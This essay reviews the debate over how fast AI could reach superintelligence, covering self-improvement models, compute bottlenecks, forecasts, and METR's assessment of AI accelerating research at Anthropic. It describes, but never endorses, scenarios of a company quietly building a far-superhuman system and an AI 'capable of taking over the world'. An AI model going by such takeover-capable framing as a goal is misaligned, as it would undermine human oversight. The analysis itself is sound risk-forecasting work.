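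AI Impacts has another reason to doubt that the first AGI would arrive fully developed. If minds far better than ours are possible, then humans have a low-quality form of general intelligence, and they didn't immediately become far more intelligent. The usual explanation is that skulls and food supplies limit brain size, whereas a company can add chips to an AI. Humans therefore show that a modest general intelligence can exist, but they are weak evidence of how long a modest AGI would stay modest.

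### What would limit the rate of progress?

Gradualists can argue that any one advantage, such as speed, will be in use long before AGI, so something else must be holding AI back. Byrnes replies that they can't say this about every advantage, and asks them to name the bottleneck that would keep AI below superintelligence for years after its first impressive results.

Greenblatt answered that the first AGI might be inefficient. In his example, training an AI takes a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. That would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices, which a large company could afford but somebody working in a basement couldn't. If running the AI also took a thousand times as much computation as a brain, the computing power that Epoch AI equated with 100,000 brains would support only about a hundred copies, too few to replace many people.

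How long the inefficiency would last depends on which trend one uses. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI methods become about three times as efficient each year, mostly through many small changes. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years. When they include better chips and higher spending, they estimate that effective compute, which measures computing power and efficiency together, grows roughly tenfold a year. That would close the gap in three years. AI that helped with the research could close it sooner.

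Byrnes rejects this comparison. His July 2026 note to *Foom & Doom 1* says that the long series of improvements in LLMs comes from features that the brain-like AGI he describes wouldn't share, particularly their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) also argues that two of the usual estimates of progress in training efficiency are misleading. He accepts an estimate that the cost of running models falls about threefold a year, but thinks this comes mostly from developers using their best models to train smaller ones. If he is right, the history of LLMs doesn't show how quickly a new method would become efficient. It could be much faster, as he expects, but he has no historical data on such a method to support this.

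Byrnes grants in a footnote that ten thousand small obstacles could limit progress just as a single large one could. He dismisses this because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is the same belief the rest of his case depends on. Someone who expects the brain to contain twenty hard-won innovations, as another commenter suggested, already has an answer to his question.

### Where is human level?

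People's abilities vary widely, so "human level" is a range. Greenblatt measures this range in standard deviations, which describe how widely abilities spread around the average. He places the best human Go player about 4.5 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program 3 above that. He thinks LLMs currently gain about one standard deviation from each tenfold increase in effective compute.

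If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an AI would take about four and a half years to go from the median person's ability to the best person's, and another three to become strongly superhuman. But Greenblatt can easily imagine each tenfold increase adding four to six standard deviations of ability by the time AGI arrives. That climb from median to best would then take nine to fourteen months, or less if AI was also speeding up research. These calculations treat ability as one quantity and extend a rough rule a long way, so they are less useful for predicting dates than for showing that how suddenly AI passes us depends as much on the gain from each increase in compute as on how fast compute grows.

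An AI crosses the human range at different times for different skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, completed only 15.8% of a set of freelance projects as well as a paid professional. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner expects AI's abilities to stay extremely uneven. People's abilities are uneven too, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans are general at all. If they aren't, they would be a strange standard for general intelligence.

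An AI with uneven skills becomes AGI only when its weakest required skill is good enough, and by then its other skills may be far beyond ours. How far beyond depends on what counts as good enough.

| What the first AGI has to match | What it would probably be like | Far above humans at once? |
|---|---|---|
| An unskilled person at every kind of intellectual work | Brilliant at some jobs and poor at others | Only at some tasks |
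| The median person on most tasks | Better than nearly everybody at many tasks, ordinary at the rest | At many tasks |
| The best person in every field | At least as good as any expert, with extra speed and many copies | Yes, almost by definition |

Byrnes's company-founding test for AGI belongs near the bottom of the table, since hardly any human could pass it. Using such a demanding test partly explains why he expects so little time between AGI and superintelligence. Someone who defines AGI as matching the median person could watch the same AI develop and say that AGI came years earlier and was unimpressive at first.

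With the median definition, the remaining question is whether quantity can make up for quality. Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Even so, they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of very fast median-level AGIs would fall short. Their view seems plausible for work that splits into small parts. It is less convincing for a problem that needs one very good idea, because a million ordinary students might not have found general relativity.

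### How likely is a leap?

A commenter who replied to Tyre gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough lasting around a month would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level. The commenter also gave about a 40% chance that very powerful AI would emerge soon after a change of method, meaning that developers had invented something within the previous year that made progress substantially faster, perhaps only for a short time. Both figures are rough estimates that don't come from a model or a count of past cases, and the commenter was quite unsure of the 40% figure.

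The reasons for these odds are mostly practical. The first version of a new method usually works badly, and developers try it on small models before they risk a large training run, so the improvement is spread over time. But companies start their largest runs only occasionally, so several improvements can reach the public together and look like one big jump.

The month-long breakthrough might give outsiders almost no warning. Customers would see ordinary new models, test scores would follow their usual trend, and then one company would have a system that could do work several stages beyond anything on sale. The company might not announce this, and outsiders could first learn of it from a sudden run of discoveries, or when the company abruptly stopped selling access to its chips and used them all itself.

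A recent change of method would leave more traces. Researchers might hear about a prototype, and the first product to use the method would probably be much better at a few things and disappointing at others. Scores would rise faster than before for several months while rivals tried to copy the method. Reasoning models spread in roughly this way. Outsiders would have some time to notice, but in the early months they could mistake the change for another useful improvement to LLMs. If the developer kept its new models private, outsiders could miss the whole period, and a gradual change inside the company would look like a leap to them.

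Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He puts the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate the possibility of such an advance. Someone could therefore reject Byrnes's basement scenario almost entirely and still take a large jump seriously, especially once AI is doing much of the research.

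## Does self-improvement begin at a threshold or build up by degrees?

Greenblatt places about half the risk of a sudden advance in the period after AI can fully automate AI research. The idea that progress might explode at that point goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

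Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that self-improvement doesn't automatically lead to an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better designers may need all their extra ability just to keep improving at the old pace.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gains when it uses its improved thinking to find further improvements. Suppose an improvement worth 10 points of ability lets an AI find another worth 8, which lets it find one worth 6.4, and so on. The total gain levels off at 50 points. If each gain instead leads to a slightly larger one, the total grows without limit. The dividing line is a ratio of 1 between successive gains, as it was between successive generations of neutrons in Fermi's nuclear pile.

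In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same problem as a fraction. The speed of improvement equals optimization power, the skilled effort put into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. If effort and difficulty both double, the speed stays the same. Bostrom described a crossover after which the AI supplies more of the effort than people do. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

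### Did AI need self-improvement to get this far?

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's early writings relied too much on the powerful abstraction of a machine repeatedly applying its intelligence to itself, and paid too little attention to how such abstractions become messier in the real world. He also thought Christiano had made a strong case that AI would progress a long way before self-improvement took over. By 2021, AI had already come far because people gave it more chips and better training, with hardly any help from AI itself.

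Yudkowsky accepted that he had missed this. While arguing with Robin Hanson, an economist who doubted that AI would advance quickly, he had concentrated on his strongest reply and overlooked the duller possibility of "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress" (TPUs are Google's AI chips). But he denied that this refuted his argument. He said he had never claimed that AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement, only that AGI could use it to go much further.

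Ngo answered that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed that people should state such premises. Yudkowsky's defence is fair, but it limits the argument to the explosive period after AGI arrives. Byrnes doesn't need the argument even for that period, since he expects a sharp takeoff without any self-improvement.

Good's machine also starts the process only once it surpasses people at everything, whereas AI companies were already using AI for a growing share of their research in 2026. People disagree about whether this counts as recursive self-improvement. In a shorter note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) report that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI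 does everything itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links "full" recursive self-improvement to systems that can build their own successors. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, call it "the threshold beyond which" AI could improve itself without human intervention. That definition implies a threshold whether progress is sudden or gradual, so it's better to ask how the speed of progress changes as AI takes over the work.

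### A threshold that nobody would notice

Economists usually begin with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, it looks like this:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time A doubles, the percentage gain that the same researchers make each year falls by about 29%.

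With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down. But if AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. After each doubling, the extra labour makes progress 52% faster and the harder ideas make it 29% slower, for a net gain of about 7% (1.52 × 0.71 ≈ 1.07). Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.75, the harder ideas outweigh the extra labour, and each doubling takes about 11% more time than the last.

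In general, replacing L with A gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if it is smaller. The table shows how long they take if λ is 0.6 and the first one takes a year.

| β | First 3 doublings | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 7.5 years | 11 years |
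| 0.6 | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.75 | 3.3 years | 17 years | 64 years |

When β is 0.5, any number of doublings fits within about 15 years, so the formula reaches infinity by then. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of self-improvement, probably no one in the field expects a real system to do this. Something would stop it first. Still, λ = β is a real threshold between very different futures. Those futures look much alike at the start and are only about half a year apart after three doublings.

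AI also takes over research gradually. Suppose that making software 1% better adds s% to the effective amount of research labour, and that s rises from 0 to 1 as AI takes over the research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling starts to take less time than the last when s passes about 0.83. When s is 0.80, each doubling takes 1.4% longer than the last, and when s is 0.87, each takes 1.5% less time. Nobody measures AI progress well enough to notice the difference. A company that was also hiring people and buying chips might see progress speed up both below and above the threshold.

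So there can be a threshold of the kind Good and Yudkowsky had in mind, even if the people who cross it see the steady build-up that Christiano expects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at every level, including those not yet measured. It also notes that A measures efficiency in this model, so the model describes an explosion in the number of AI workers. Real progress could be faster if those workers also made themselves cleverer.

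### The last few percent

Research as a whole could also speed up abruptly for the same reason that a single project does when AI takes over its last few tasks. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes 1/(1−f) times as fast.

| Share of the work AI does | Time for a 100-day project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 days | 10 times |
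| 99% | 1 day | 100 times |

If AI's share rises by ten percentage points a year, research takes nine years to become ten times as fast, and only about eleven more months to become a hundred times as fast. Output can therefore rise sharply near the end even if each AI is only slightly better than the last and nobody finds a missing ingredient.

But the automated share may not rise steadily, because the last tasks are probably the hardest. If the part left to people halves each year, the speed-up doubles each year, which is fast but smooth. An abrupt jump in the speed-up therefore depends on AI mastering the remaining tasks in quick succession. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal updates from a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, lists a February 2026 forecast by Thomas Kwa that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

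The formula also overstates the speedup because it leaves out the time AI takes to do its share of the work. If AI works ten times as fast as a person, it can't speed up research more than tenfold. Research would already be going about five times as fast when AI did 90% of the work, so automating the last 10% would less than double its speed.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson built both mechanisms into a large model of takeoff in 2023, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He ranked AI systems by effective compute and estimated how much more of it an AI needs to do 100% of jobs than to do 20%. His estimates ranged from ten to a billion times as much, with the most likely values around ten thousand. He expected effective compute to grow tenfold a year for a while. At that rate, a ten-thousand-fold increase would take four years, but he estimated three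 because AI would do more of the research along the way.

One of Davidson's rough calculations shows why he expected such speed near the end. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time of AGI, the easy ideas have been found, and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But training an AGI takes far more computing power than running one, so a company could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of its training chips. Dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson put it at about a month.

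Davidson ran the model many times with different values for its sixteen main inputs and about fifty smaller ones. The explosion usually still occurs, but it disappears if adding researchers hardly helps, if some other resource limits research, or if one uses his most conservative set of assumptions. His dates have held up poorly. He guessed that heavy investment in AI would start in about 2034, and his central date for human-level AI was 2043. The poor dates are only weak evidence against the shape of his curve, which comes from the feedback between AI and research.

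### Waiting for chips and experiments

A hundred million AI researchers would all need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its models.

How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Economists describe how easily one resource can replace another with a number, ρ, which is negative when substitution is difficult. Davidson used −0.5. If labour and computing power start out equally important, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips then makes research only 3.3 times as productive. On these assumptions, even unlimited labour makes research only four times as productive, so 100 million copies would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

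Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power, using ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model, researchers can replace it readily, and an intelligence explosion on existing chips looks possible. In the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the biggest models, researchers can hardly replace it, and such an explosion looks very unlikely. The data don't settle which version is right. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and chips and compare the results, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

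Some new methods help only in very large training runs. If all improvements were like that, a company that stopped adding chips would also stop gaining from better methods, however many AI researchers it had. But companies may have found so many methods of this kind because they kept buying chips and had no reason to look for others, whereas AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look.

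Self-improvement is also limited by how long each round of it takes. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Computer speed would become infinite after four years. But this requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, and training a model or building a chip factory takes time however clever the designer is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if the time per round has a minimum, growth can be extremely fast but can't reach infinity in a finite time.

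Progress may still be fast even if each generation of AI takes some minimum time. If every generation took a month and was 1.5 times as good as the last, AI would improve about 130-fold in a year. The essay describes a plausible path in which progress starts at human speed, accelerates for a time as AI takes over and the generations shorten, continues at a steady machine-driven rate, and finally levels off. Even if the shape of the curve didn't change, a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

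### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham, who works at METR, wrote the September 2026 paper with Whitfill and seven other economists. They wanted to know whether AI has reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. This doesn't require AI to do all the research, and full automation doesn't guarantee it. What matters is the product of three numbers:

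- how much AI methods improve for each 1% of extra research effort
- how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes as its methods improve

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is more than 1: the return on research effort, the capability points gained when methods become more efficient, and the rise in research productivity per point. The economists put the return at about 1, because the efficiency of AI methods has roughly tripled each year, and so have the people and chips behind them. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Making methods about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15).

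To estimate the actual figure, the economists compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required about a ninefold gain, and they think even fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

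Small changes to the inputs could reverse this result. The 9% is an average over a year or more of models. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the required 15%. That requirement is also uncertain, because the paper lists estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.5 times in small training runs to 10 times when every kind of improvement is included. With research inputs still tripling, a gain of 1.5 times would raise the requirement to about 42%, while a gain of 10 times would lower it to 7%, which AI would already have passed. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

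Passing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting explosion either. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The whole process would still cost just over half as much, and further improvements to that step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress surges until AI runs out of things it can easily improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will clear them quickly and then contribute little until somebody builds a taller one.

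An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might rapidly improve at mathematics, programming and making algorithms more efficient, because a computer can check the results, but hardly improve at messier work. Progress would then look explosive inside an AI company but might look ordinary to someone running a hospital. However, a narrow system could discover a way for AI to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings, and the gains would then spread.

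Money creates another feedback loop, because better AI earns more, which pays for more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at the automation of just 13% of tasks. That figure depends on the assumption that the tasks left to people never slow down the automated ones. If they do, extra AI workers add less and less, and growth slows unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Nobody has been able to test this assumption properly, so the threshold could be very close or a long way off.

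### The sceptics

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam looks at the same model in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) and argues that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues, 9% against 15%, suggest it would have to be less than twice as strong. Their formula gives Naam's range if AI made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. So the answer depends heavily on how much AI has sped up research, which is hard to measure.

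Naam also argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their present pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. β represents this effect. If he is right, AI could do more of the research every year while progress stayed on its old trend. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that he could be underestimating it, as many forecasters have.

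His argument's main weakness is that it describes the feedback as it is now. If AI goes from doing half of the research to doing nine-tenths, its contribution under the simple formula above rises from a doubling of speed to a tenfold increase. A loop that is five times too weak this year could be strong enough soon afterwards, unless chips or experiments limit it. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, says he is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice. He writes in his introduction that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) says he has become increasingly sceptical that debates about AI safety should centre on an explosion.

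Toby Ord thinks the course of self-improvement depends on what kind of work AI research requires. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he distinguished hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping whatever works, from rare creative ideas, such as connectionism (the approach behind neural networks) and the insight that intelligence is related to compressing information. Today's models may manage the hill climbing, but he thinks they haven't shown that they can produce such ideas. If AI research mostly needs small changes, he thinks growth could be "really explosive". If it needs a new idea every so often, AI would improve quickly and then stall until somebody had one.

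In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a study that gives Ord some support. The researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and set AI agents to work on them. The human researchers marked the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed at almost everything else. They stuck with approaches that clearly weren't working, made poor use of feedback, and couldn't decide what evidence would answer the question.

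That is a serious weakness in a scientist, but it may matter less at an AI company, where a person can choose the question and the agents can test thousands of answers. According to Genewein and colleagues, most past gains in efficiency came from many small changes. This supports the view that hill climbing can achieve a lot, although people made those changes within a framework that somebody first had to invent. AI could also help with rare ideas indirectly, by making it quick to test every odd suggestion that people haven't had time to try.

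Ord thinks an explosion is unlikely but credible. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. He means AI that is capable of taking over the world and that makes science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. In July he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months. He also doubts that an explosion inside a data centre would transform the economy straight away. He compares the resulting AI to an amazingly bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but wouldn't yet be ready to run Apple. He guesses that gaining the experience could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

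### How far apart are the forecasts?

In August 2025, experts METR surveyed gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different events, but the forecasts show little agreement about the next few years.

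On 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has studied the economics of automation, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026), who hosted the debate, reports that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that this difference isn't huge, and that even a 20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

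Their central forecasts differ much more than those odds suggest. Erdil takes an early explosion seriously but expects progress to take much longer, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

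## How much has AI been measured to speed up AI research?

Erdil and Kokotajlo give different dates partly because they expect AI to speed up AI research at different rates. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies, which decide what to publish about themselves. The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

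METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. Its staff also saw scores for unreleased models, but didn't ask to try those models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly for analysing the data.

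Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

### Twice as fast on what scale?

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index gives each model an ability rating and each test a difficulty rating, chosen to best fit the models' actual results. A model whose ability matches a test's difficulty should score about 50%, and a more able model should score higher. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both.

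In METR's main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range is wide because ability has no natural unit. Going from half marks on one test to half marks on a harder one might count as a gain of five points or ten, depending on how much harder the second test is, and researchers can only infer that from other models' results. The best models also get nearly full marks on more and more of Anthropic's tests, so the tests provide less information at the top of the scale, where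 any acceleration would show.

Ordinary progress after October 2025 would also look like an acceleration if Anthropic had progressed slowly before then. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an exaggeration, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other developers' models are.

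One unusually good model could also produce a high average for the year without any lasting change in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, with ordinary progress before and after. He argues that the unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

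### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The team thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

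Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions leave METR's judgement as the main public evidence for the most important number in the assessment. Even full access might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

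Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

progress in AI methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company adds no computing power for experiments, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, because most of the extra ideas have to wait for computing power to test them. The table compares this case with one in which the company increases its computing power for experiments by the same factor as its researchers' productivity.

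| Researchers' productivity | Progress if research computing stays fixed | Progress if research computing grows to match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to behave like the company in the last column. When researchers have more ideas to test, each extra chip becomes more valuable, so the company should buy chips or move them from other work. If the price per chip stays the same however many it uses, the formula implies that research computing should grow in proportion to productivity. AI then accounts for 55% of their combined effect and computing for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research computing.

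This is an argument about what Anthropic should have done, and no public data show that it did. Chips may also become more expensive, especially if the company has to take them from paying customers. For AI to get 80% of the joint credit under this formula, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time research computing doubled. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, also reports that when someone suggested Anthropic was simply slow to move its chips, Tadepalli replied that he would be "shocked" if AI companies didn't think about this constantly.

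Part of the dispute is over how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips. If the chips were worth using only because AI had made researchers faster, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli's split matters more to a government considering limits on research computing. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but the company couldn't add chips, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

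### How much faster are the researchers themselves?

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger speed-up in human work, because models improve through more training compute as well as better methods. If training compute and the efficiency of AI methods each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If training compute still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient that year, an improvement that would have taken three years at the earlier rate.

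Cotra takes the speed-up in methods to be two to three times. She assumes that labour and research computing matter equally, and that AI speeds up only the labour. The gain in labour then has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she suggests that researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive to sustain the doubled pace.

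If research computing grew to match, as Tadepalli expects, a threefold gain in methods would require only a threefold gain in productivity, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. The same test scores could therefore reflect very different amounts of help from AI. This matters for the feedback calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated that self-sustaining acceleration would require about a ninefold gain over an earlier range of models.

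Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

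Kwa argued in a July note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. For example, suppose an engineer used to spend a third of the week on code. If code can partly substitute for other work, as computing does for labour in Tadepalli's formula, eight times the code makes the engineer twice as productive (8^(1/3) = 2). But if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and discussion, even instant coding would make the engineer only 1.5 times as productive, and most of the extra code would have little value.

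In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was more cautious than Kwa about the speedup of research as a whole. It said AI had made AI research at the company significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which readers could easily have taken to mean much less than two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

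METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The tests that might have shown this more clearly were running out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the company kept its "low" rating but held it less confidently, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

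Anthropic's safety policy also defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing or other inputs. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Tadepalli's argument makes the second condition harder to judge, because someone would have to decide whether chips bought to keep up with AI count as a separate cause.

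### Why staff estimates mislead

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

In a trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks from their own projects and chose at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

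The tools in that trial are now long out of date. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. The follow-up probably missed much of the benefit. Because it sometimes forbade AI, the programmers who gained the most from AI tended to drop out, as did the tasks where it helped most. The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but the programmers' mistake about it is still relevant.

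The programmers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, an error of about one and a half times. An equal error would only reduce a figure of 12 to 8, so it isn't large enough to explain away a figure like that. But estimates may be further off when AI does most of the work, because people have to imagine how long they would have taken without it. They may also count work they would never have done by hand. If someone uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken two days, they have saved two days only if the chart was worth two days' work.

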